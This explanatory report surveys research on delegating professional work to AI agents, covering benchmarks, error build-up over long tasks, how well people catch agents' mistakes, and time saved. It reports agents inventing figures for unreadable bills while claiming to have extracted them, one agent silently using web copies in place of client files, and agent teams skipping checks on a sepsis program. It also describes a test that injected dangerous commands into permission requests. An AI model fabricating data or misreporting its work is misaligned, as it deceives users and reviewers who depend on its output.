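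MBABench-2.0 gives less weight to cosmetic criteria, such as aligning numbers to the right, and tolerates a few violations, so a stray formatting error shouldn't fail a good workbook. The other criteria matter more to people who will keep using the workbook, such as a finance team that will update the model every month. An owner who needs one estimate for tomorrow's meeting can ignore most of them.

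### When there is no single right number

Valuing a company requires assumptions that competent people disagree on. Lu and colleagues took 108 pairings of professional workbooks, each about the same company, and used one analyst's figures to grade the other's. The median score was 33 percent. Among the 14 pairings that used the same year's accounts and stated a share price, none had prices within 10 percent of each other.

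Much of the disagreement concerns the discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money. Two analysts' rates for the same company typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points. A company might generate $10 million in cash next year, with that amount growing by 2 percent a year forever. At a discount rate of 8 percent it would be worth 10 / (0.08 − 0.02), or about $167 million, and at 9.5 percent about $133 million.

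GAUGE therefore checks most assumptions of this kind against the range that professionals use. All 24 agents did worse on judgement than on mechanical construction, by a median of 26 percentage points. The gap was 15 points for Fable 5 and under four for the senior analysts. About 40 percent of the agents' discount rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12 percent in professional workbooks. This suggests that agents often picked a reasonable round number instead of deriving a rate for the company. The agents almost always defined free cash flow correctly, but only 2 percent of their workbooks separated spending to maintain the business from spending to grow it. Giving the agents typical industry figures improved their valuations only a little.

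If someone delegates a valuation to an agent, the workbook will probably balance and look professional, but its weakest part will be the assumptions that determine the answer.

### Spreadsheets as part of a larger project

The information for a company spreadsheet is often scattered across emails, meeting notes and old files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that gives AI agents this kind of work, with 91 assignments from four simulated several-week projects. The agents produce financial models, board presentations and other deliverables from a collection that includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another. AI graders check each deliverable against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with another model's.

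At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 led overall but had an all-pass rate of only 3 percent. On 31 of the 91 assignments, no model met more than half of the requirements. The stronger models met about 55 percent of the requirements they could satisfy from the instructions alone, but only about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered something unusable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, including some hidden in the files.

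Files were better presented when agents checked how they looked, as was also true of the PDFs and slides in GDPval. Fable 5 inspected images of its files about 21 times per assignment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did and often submitted files without viewing them.

Newer models have overtaken Fable 5. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1811, narrowly ahead of the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796. Like the GDPval-AA ratings, these Elo ratings don't show how many deliverables are good enough to use. The test is also easier than a real project in one respect, because each assignment is a separate run. An agent that gets a forecast wrong in the first week doesn't have to build on it in the third.

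## How do errors build up over long assignments?

Errors accumulate unevenly over long assignments. When Microsoft researchers had AI models edit the same document 20 times, the three best models damaged about a quarter of its content on average, mostly in a few large failures. On software tasks, the best agents can now finish work that takes a person about a week, but they are reliable only on much shorter tasks.

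### Multiplying the chances

The simplest way to predict an agent's success on a long assignment is to multiply the success rates of its steps, as in the earlier calculations for legal memos and workbooks. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. At 99 percent per step, that is 90 percent over 10 steps but only 37 percent over 100. An agent that looks almost perfect on short work would therefore usually fail on long work. This matters more now that many Codex users request jobs estimated at over eight hours.

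This model assumes that every step is equally risky, that one error doesn't lead to others, and that nobody repairs an error once it occurs. The evidence on long assignments contradicts all three assumptions to some degree.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of working files from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

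Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, one document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger, so software can measure the damage without an expert's reference answer. The model gets each instruction in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

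The software compares meaning rather than wording. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The table gives results for six of the 19 models. The loss per interaction is the constant rate of loss that would produce the final score.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Loss per interaction |
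|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 9.1% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 percent over 20 interactions, equivalent to a compounding loss of about 1.4 percent per interaction. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short trial would have missed some of the differences between models. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20.

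The losses slowed as the interactions went on. The top three models lost about 5 percent in the first two interactions and less than 1 percent in the last two. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 percent after 20 interactions and 58.7 percent after 100. At a constant rate of loss, it would have fallen to about 21 percent. One likely reason for the slowdown is that each document had at most ten different edits, which the researchers repeated, and an edit may do most of its damage the first time. The models still introduced some new errors on the repeats.

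### A few large failures

Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more. Critical failures caused about 80 percent of the damage, and in many other rounds the document came back nearly intact. Even after 20 interactions, 62 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure. Someone who gave it ten ledgers would be more likely to get back six with little damage and four with a serious fault than ten with slight errors.

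The failures were concentrated in particular documents and edits, as in the legal assignments. Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure in 13.7 percent of its first round trips. If every round trip carried that risk independently, 77 percent of its runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 50 percent did.

How much content the models preserved depended heavily on the type of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98 percent of the content, the study's standard for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder for the models than local changes.

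Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Damage from stronger models may therefore be harder to spot, because a changed figure is less obvious than a missing page.

### Tools, irrelevant files and longer documents

When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores were an average of six points lower than without the tools. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. The models processed two to five times as much text when they used tools, and they still tended to write out whole files themselves instead of using code to change single lines. GPT-5.4 used code more than the older models did, which may be why its score fell less than average.

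Irrelevant files did more harm as the work went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. GPT-5.4 also did worse with longer documents. It preserved 91.4 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 59.9 percent of documents ten times as long.

### How far the result applies

Few professionals would let an AI edit a document 20 times without looking at it, as DELEGATE-52 does, and commercial products have more safeguards than the test's basic set-up. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers wrote after the paper attracted attention, accepts both points and describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It says that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, better coordination between steps and tools built for a particular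 field. The test also doesn't measure whether the model completed the user's task or whether the user was satisfied.

These are fair limits on the result, but the note includes no scores for a production system, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards help. Some automatic checks may help less than expected. When asked to judge how closely two documents matched, GPT-5.4 gave ratings that explained less than a quarter of the variation in the true scores on the harder cases. Software that compares every entry in a ledger with the original would be a stronger check, but it has to be built for each type of document.

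The round trips could bias the scores in either direction. Half of the interactions undo earlier work, which people rarely ask for, so a real document might go through fewer risky changes. But models carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six steps, and a partial edit is easier to reverse.

All the models date from March 2026 or earlier. The final score rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later. Current models therefore probably do less damage, but how much less is unknown.

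### Task length in human hours

METR, the group that had maintainers review agents' code, measures the length of an assignment by how long it takes a person. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

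The success curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^b, where t is that time, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b is about 0.8.

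The next table uses these values to compare METR's curve with the multiplication model. In the multiplication model, every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, so the chance of success is 0.5^(t/h).

| GPT-5's chance of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length if risks multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
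| 99% | about 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon is less than a fifth of the 50 percent one because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a user has to choose much shorter tasks to raise the chance of success substantially. The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

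GPT-5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than multiplying a constant hourly success rate would predict. For a nine-hour task, METR's curve gives it a 24 percent chance of success, while multiplication gives only 6 percent. Length is evidently only part of what makes a task hard. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its chance had been 50 percent on each of six attempts at every task, it would have succeeded every time on less than 2 percent of them.

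### A week of software work

METR's estimates have risen quickly. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 to 3.6 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
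| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is Astra's 50 percent horizon and its success rate falls as gradually with task length as GPT-5's, its 80 percent horizon would be about seven hours.

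The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the other times. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent when the human data were handled differently. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 or 92 hours.

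Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

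### From software to other professions

Astra's result doesn't show that it could handle a week of legal due diligence. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can score their results. The people METR timed also had little background on each task, so a one-week horizon corresponds to a week's work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

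Total hours can also exaggerate the difficulty of a professional assignment. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, looking for one clause in 200 unrelated contracts is a short task repeated 200 times, although the chance of at least one mistake still grows with the number of contracts. A merger memo is a longer task in METR's sense because a definition in one contract can change the meaning of another.

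Work that requires judgement is harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5's designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" for models a year ago.

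Time horizons in everyday use may be far shorter than METR's. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam estimated the 80 percent horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. These are one person's estimates, and the gap could partly reflect different definitions of success. However, OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

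### Repairs and early mistakes

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates an agent's reliability if the agent repairs its own errors. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time on each of 100 steps has a 37 percent chance of a flawless result. If it finds and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1 percent of steps end up wrong, and that chance rises to 90 percent. Coding agents repair errors this way when a failed test leads them to correct the code.

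*When Tools Lie* (2026) tested whether agents could still solve 31 maths problems when at most one tool call per problem returned a false result. Accuracy fell most when the agents did no checking, and requiring them to reflect on their results made the drop much smaller. Checking can also cause errors if an agent rejects a correct result. The experiment was small, and an agent can probably recognise a wrong calculation more easily than a misread contract.

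An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows. If the same agent repairs nothing and its first error makes all later steps wrong, its chance of a flawless result is still 37 percent, but on average only 63 of the 100 steps are right, instead of 99. Anyone who measured 63 percent accuracy per step and multiplied it across all 100 steps would wrongly conclude that the agent almost never produces flawless work.

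In both spreadsheets and research, early errors can carry through to later work. In AA-AnalystAgent, more than half of the failed attempts began with a wrong source or interpretation that the agent never reconsidered. In DELEGATE-52, some later edits became impossible because earlier errors had destroyed the content to be edited. Checking a result is therefore most useful just before other work starts to depend on it. For a valuation, that means confirming the source figures before the agent builds the model.

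### Work that a person corrects along the way

In real use, success also falls as assignments get longer. Anthropic found that, in conversations from November 2025, Claude succeeded at most tasks, but less often at complex ones and at those that would take a person longer. Claude itself judged success, using only the transcripts.

Claude completed a task with minimal back-and-forth in only 32 percent of the chat conversations. In many of the others, the user broke the work into parts or corrected it along the way, so a task that would take a person five hours might have reached Claude as ten shorter requests.

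Suppose an agent is writing a ten-part market report for an analyst and gets each part right 95 percent of the time. Working unattended, it would get the whole report right 60 percent of the time. If the analyst reads each part before the agent starts the next, and catches and corrects four out of five errors, the chance of a fully correct report rises to 90 percent. Correcting a mistake early also stops it from spreading into later parts.

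Users also tend to bring Claude work they expect it to do well, and they can abandon an attempt that starts badly, whereas a benchmark assigns the same tasks to every agent. So a success rate from real conversations can't predict how well an unattended agent would do on work of the same length.

A time horizon also doesn't limit what a person and an agent can finish together, because the person can divide a week-long project into shorter pieces. The person needs to know the subject well enough to see which pieces depend on one another, and to read the agent's work carefully. If the analyst caught only one error in five, the chance of a correct report would rise from 60 percent to just 66 percent.

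## Can people catch the mistakes in agents' work?

People often catch only about half of the mistakes in agents' work, and far fewer when they approve an agent's actions one after another. Running tests, looking up sources and adding a second reviewer all help. The hardest mistakes to catch are those that look like finished work, such as invented figures in a tidy spreadsheet.

### What gets through

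The share of deliverables still flawed after review equals the share flawed before review multiplied by the share of flaws the reviewer misses. Suppose an agent writes 100 contract memos and 20 of them have a serious flaw. A lawyer who catches and repairs 70 percent of the flaws fixes 14 memos, so six flawed ones reach clients.

Whether 6 percent is acceptable depends on how often a professional would make serious mistakes. An associate who makes them in ten of 100 memos does worse than the agent and its reviewer together. But the firm could have the same lawyer review the associate's memos too, and she would then miss only three of the ten flawed ones. To get the agent's error rate down to 3 percent as well, the lawyer would have to catch 85 percent of its flawed memos.

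Professionals make many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker searched 60 randomly chosen papers on AI for mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of those it flagged, or more than four per paper. They considered 86 substantive. In a separate test, the checker found only 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes, so the papers probably contained more mistakes than it flagged.

### How often people notice a wrong result

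In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had employees of a large technology company judge answers from a web-search agent. In one study, 12 people used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, an explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. In a follow-up, 12 other people used either the agent's ordinary log or a new display that added the checklist and links to it.

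Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of a narrower kind of checking. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before running a command. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which is accepting an AI's answer without reasoning for oneself. Participants solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports the results for 359 of them.

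| Who checked | What they had to catch | Share caught | Share still flawed, if 20% were flawed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 technology employees, with a flowchart | A wrong answer from a web agent | 39% | 12% |
| The same people, with links to evidence | A wrong answer from a web agent | 52% | 10% |
| The same people, with a checklist | A wrong answer from a web agent | 65% | 7% |
| 12 other employees, with either display | A wrong answer from a web agent | 54% | 9% |
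| 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | 14% | 17% |
| 359 puzzle solvers | A wrong answer from a chatbot | 20% | 16% |

The last column only illustrates how much the catch rate matters, because the experiments used very different errors. The differences between the three summaries are also uncertain, because each summary came with its own questions and people made only 23 judgements of wrong answers with each.

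The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent, with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the new display also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks beside each requirement, which repeated the agent's own claims about what it had done. PsyPost reports a similar effect in the puzzle experiment, where access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when the chatbot was wrong.

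People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Many checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, and missed an error elsewhere. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

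Most of these participants had little at stake, which may have made them careless. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-trust in AI was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Professionals may catch more mistakes than puzzle solvers do. But experts can still miss them, as Sullivan & Cromwell did when it submitted a court filing with false citations.

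The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A partner who has to open eight contracts to check one sentence has a similar reason to let it pass.

### Invented data in a tidy spreadsheet

Some errors are hard to catch because the agent covers up a failure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with freelancers from Upwork on 16 work tasks, such as analysing data or designing a logo. Three freelancers did each task. The agents worked much faster, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower.

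In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies instead. The reports were public, so the switch probably did little harm, but it could ruin work that depends on a client's private files.

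Suppose an agent copying amounts from 50 bills into a spreadsheet can't read five of them. If it leaves those five cells blank, the reviewer will see the gaps. If it fills them with invented amounts, she has to compare all 50 cells with the bills to find the errors, which is most of the work she delegated. The agent fails on five bills in both cases, but she will probably catch far fewer of the failures in the second.

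A summary of an agent's steps may not help a person catch its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used software to describe what agents had done, the descriptions often just restated the user's instructions. One recorded that the agent had extracted data from five receipts, when it had made up five entries. The researchers suggest that training may encourage agents to invent data by rewarding them for producing a result without checking how they produced it. The agents in the study ran on 2025 models, and newer ones may invent data less often.

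People may also be less critical of a finished product than of an answer in a conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, about an eighth of which produced something like a document, an app or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations than in the rest, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). Some users may have checked the product outside the conversation, for example by running the code, and facts matter less in some products than in others. The differences are also small, so they are weak evidence that a polished product makes people less critical.

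### Catching a flaw is not the same as fixing it

The lawyer in the first example repaired every flaw she caught. If she had returned the memo to the agent instead, the agent might have failed again. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often expert feedback helps, using 322 past jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job and graded the agents' work against it. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement labelled critical or important. Agents that failed could try again after reading the freelancers' comments.

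| Model | Jobs completed alone | After one round of feedback | Share of second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

An expert's explanation of what was wrong helped every model, but about four in five second attempts still failed. A client would then have to give more feedback or finish the job themselves. Part of the improvement may come from simply trying again, since agents' results vary between attempts.

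All seven researchers work at Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers and so benefits from evidence that agents need human experts. The jobs were simple and well defined, and the agents had no web access, so the completion rates don't apply to current agents with better tools.

Feedback is less useful when the reviewer can't see where a fault lies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people commented only on a coding agent's visible output, and the agent never completed a full task. Many faults in the code can produce the same wrong output, so the comments didn't lead the agent to the cause.

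### From approving every step to stepping in

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of the agent's turns to about 9 percent.

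Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but users who have stopped approving actions can only step in by interrupting. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), while 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow or doing too much.

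Users may not lose much protection by giving up step-by-step approval. They approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. In the experiment with paid testers, people stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. They don't show how many safe commands the check would block. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose.

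Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They can reject a plan because they changed their minds, but they evidently think about a plan more carefully than about the fiftieth command they are asked to approve. They also see the plan before the work starts, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

If reviewers become less careful after a run of good work, a better agent brings less benefit than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose the share of flawed deliverables falls from 20 to 5 percent, but the share of those flaws that reviewers catch also falls, from 70 to 20 percent. Flawed work that gets past review then falls only from 6 to 4 percent of all deliverables.

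### When a colleague becomes the reviewer

If the person who delegated the work doesn't check it, the recipient may have to. In September 2025, Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, surveyed 1,004 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks complete but is unhelpful or wrong. Forty percent believed they had received some in the past month, and workers estimated on average that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. Fifty-four percent of managers reported receiving it, compared with 38.5 percent of other staff. According to The Decoder, 42 percent of respondents said they had less trust in colleagues who sent it.

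These figures measure what recipients believed. Some recipients probably blamed AI for a colleague's poor writing, and none could report errors they didn't notice. The survey therefore shows that bad work often gets past the sender, but its 15.4 percent figure is not an error rate for AI.

### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

A firm could have agents check one another's work, but adding agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager that divided the work and eight programmers. The paper repeated the comparison with five Claude models, using the same model for every agent each time.

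One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Programs written by teams of agents tended to save money but miss more patients than those written by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with the other two models.

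Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to read the agents' records and found that teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Each programming agent had stuck to its own part, which is usually what a user wants, but none took responsibility for the whole program.

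The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points. Combining the two raised it by 32 points, more than the single agent's 24-point advantage.

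In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same remedy was the most reliable, but failure to check explained less of the difference. Both tasks involved a trade-off with no correct answer, so a lower safety score is not a mistake in the way a wrong figure in a valuation is. The study is better evidence about who checks than about how many ordinary errors teams make, and it covers only Claude models.

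### Checks that have evidence behind them

AI reviewers can find many errors when asked to check a complete piece of work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real scientific papers. The best system caught 71 percent of them in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning, while the weakest caught less than 5 percent of even the blatant ones. Running tests helped most with numerical errors. A version of Claude Code that wrote and ran short programs to check calculations caught 91 percent of those in the astrophysics papers. Tests still miss problems they don't check for, such as those that led the maintainers to reject working code.

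Looking up the source also works, at least for AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that another model had written about companies' accounts, and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. In all 20 reviews where it looked up the line that exposed a wrong figure, it fixed the figure. But in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, depending on whether the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. Some people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study likewise never opened all the evidence, and others treated its presence as proof.

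The evidence on checklists is mixed. People did best with a checklist in the first display study, but in the follow-up they caught no more errors with the display that included one. Reviewers who fill in the checklist themselves would at least avoid relying on the agent's ticks.

The evidence for adding a second reviewer is stronger. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate as reviewers are added. In *To Err Is Human*, about one in six of the AI checker's flags was wrong.

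If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws independently, both miss only 9 percent, so the 20 flawed memos in the first example would fall to about two. But real reviewers miss some of the same flaws. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Language models also often repeat one another's grading mistakes, so a second reviewer helps most if it works differently from the first.

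Neither reviewer will easily find an omission without knowing what the work should contain. Deciding before reading the agent's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A partner could prepare by listing the contract terms she expects to matter before she opens the memo, and then look for each of them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people's capacity to review doesn't grow when agents produce more. A firm with too many deliverables to check can review a random sample, although the support for this comes from arithmetic rather than from these experiments. If 5 percent of deliverables are flawed, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one flawed item. A reviewer who recognises only half of the flaws has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling can warn a firm that an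 agent has become less reliable, but it doesn't fix flaws in the work outside the sample.

The firm can measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes by planting errors, as the experiments did. Suppose she catches 12 of 20 planted errors and finds real flaws in six of the 60 sampled deliverables. If real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, about ten of the 60 were flawed and she missed four.

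## Does delegation save time once checking and repair are counted?

Delegation saves time when reviewing the agent's work and redoing its failures take less time than doing the job oneself. On the GDPval assignments, GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than professionals, but review and rework reduced the gain to 12 percent. The best evidence from practice comes from programmers. AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025 and have probably sped them up since. But the amount of software they release has grown far less than the amount of code they write.

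### The break-even success rate

Suppose a lawyer could write a contract memo herself in H minutes. If she delegates it, she spends I minutes on instructions, W minutes waiting and R minutes reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, she discards the memo and spends H minutes writing her own. On average, delegation saves time if

I + W + R + (1 − p)H < H

which rearranges to

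p > (I + W + R) / H

Time spent waiting for the agent counts only if the professional can't do other work in the meantime, and writing the instructions may take only a few minutes. If both times are negligible, delegation saves time only when the agent's success rate exceeds R/H, where R is her review time and H is the time she would need to do the task herself.

How easy the work is to check therefore matters as much as how good the agent is. If a programmer needs an hour to fix a bug and five minutes to check the agent's fix, delegating saves time as long as the agent succeeds more than 8 percent of the time. A lawyer who needs four hours to write a memo and three to check it, because she has to reread the contracts for omissions, saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 75 percent of the time.

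METR (2026) notes that tasks may need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating when they are hard to verify and mistakes have serious consequences. It also warns that an agent that needs help half as often may not halve the human work, because its remaining failures are probably more complex and take longer to fix.

### What GDPval's times imply

In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task on the 220 tasks in the main results, and expert graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task. The break-even success rate is therefore 109/404, or 27 percent.

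The calculation counts a success only when experts preferred the model's work to the professional's, and assumes the professional would redo everything else from scratch. The table shows how many times faster each approach would be than an unaided professional. A value below 1 means delegation is slower.

| Model | Win rate, not counting ties | Model alone, with no review | One attempt, then redo failures | Repeat until an attempt succeeds |
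|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

For GPT-5, one attempt takes about 4.5 minutes of model time and 109 minutes of review. Redoing 61 percent of the tasks adds an average of 246 minutes per task, for a total of 360. Delegation therefore saves 44 minutes on a job that takes a professional nearly seven hours. GPT-5 costs 474 times less than a professional before review, but only 1.18 times less after review and rework.

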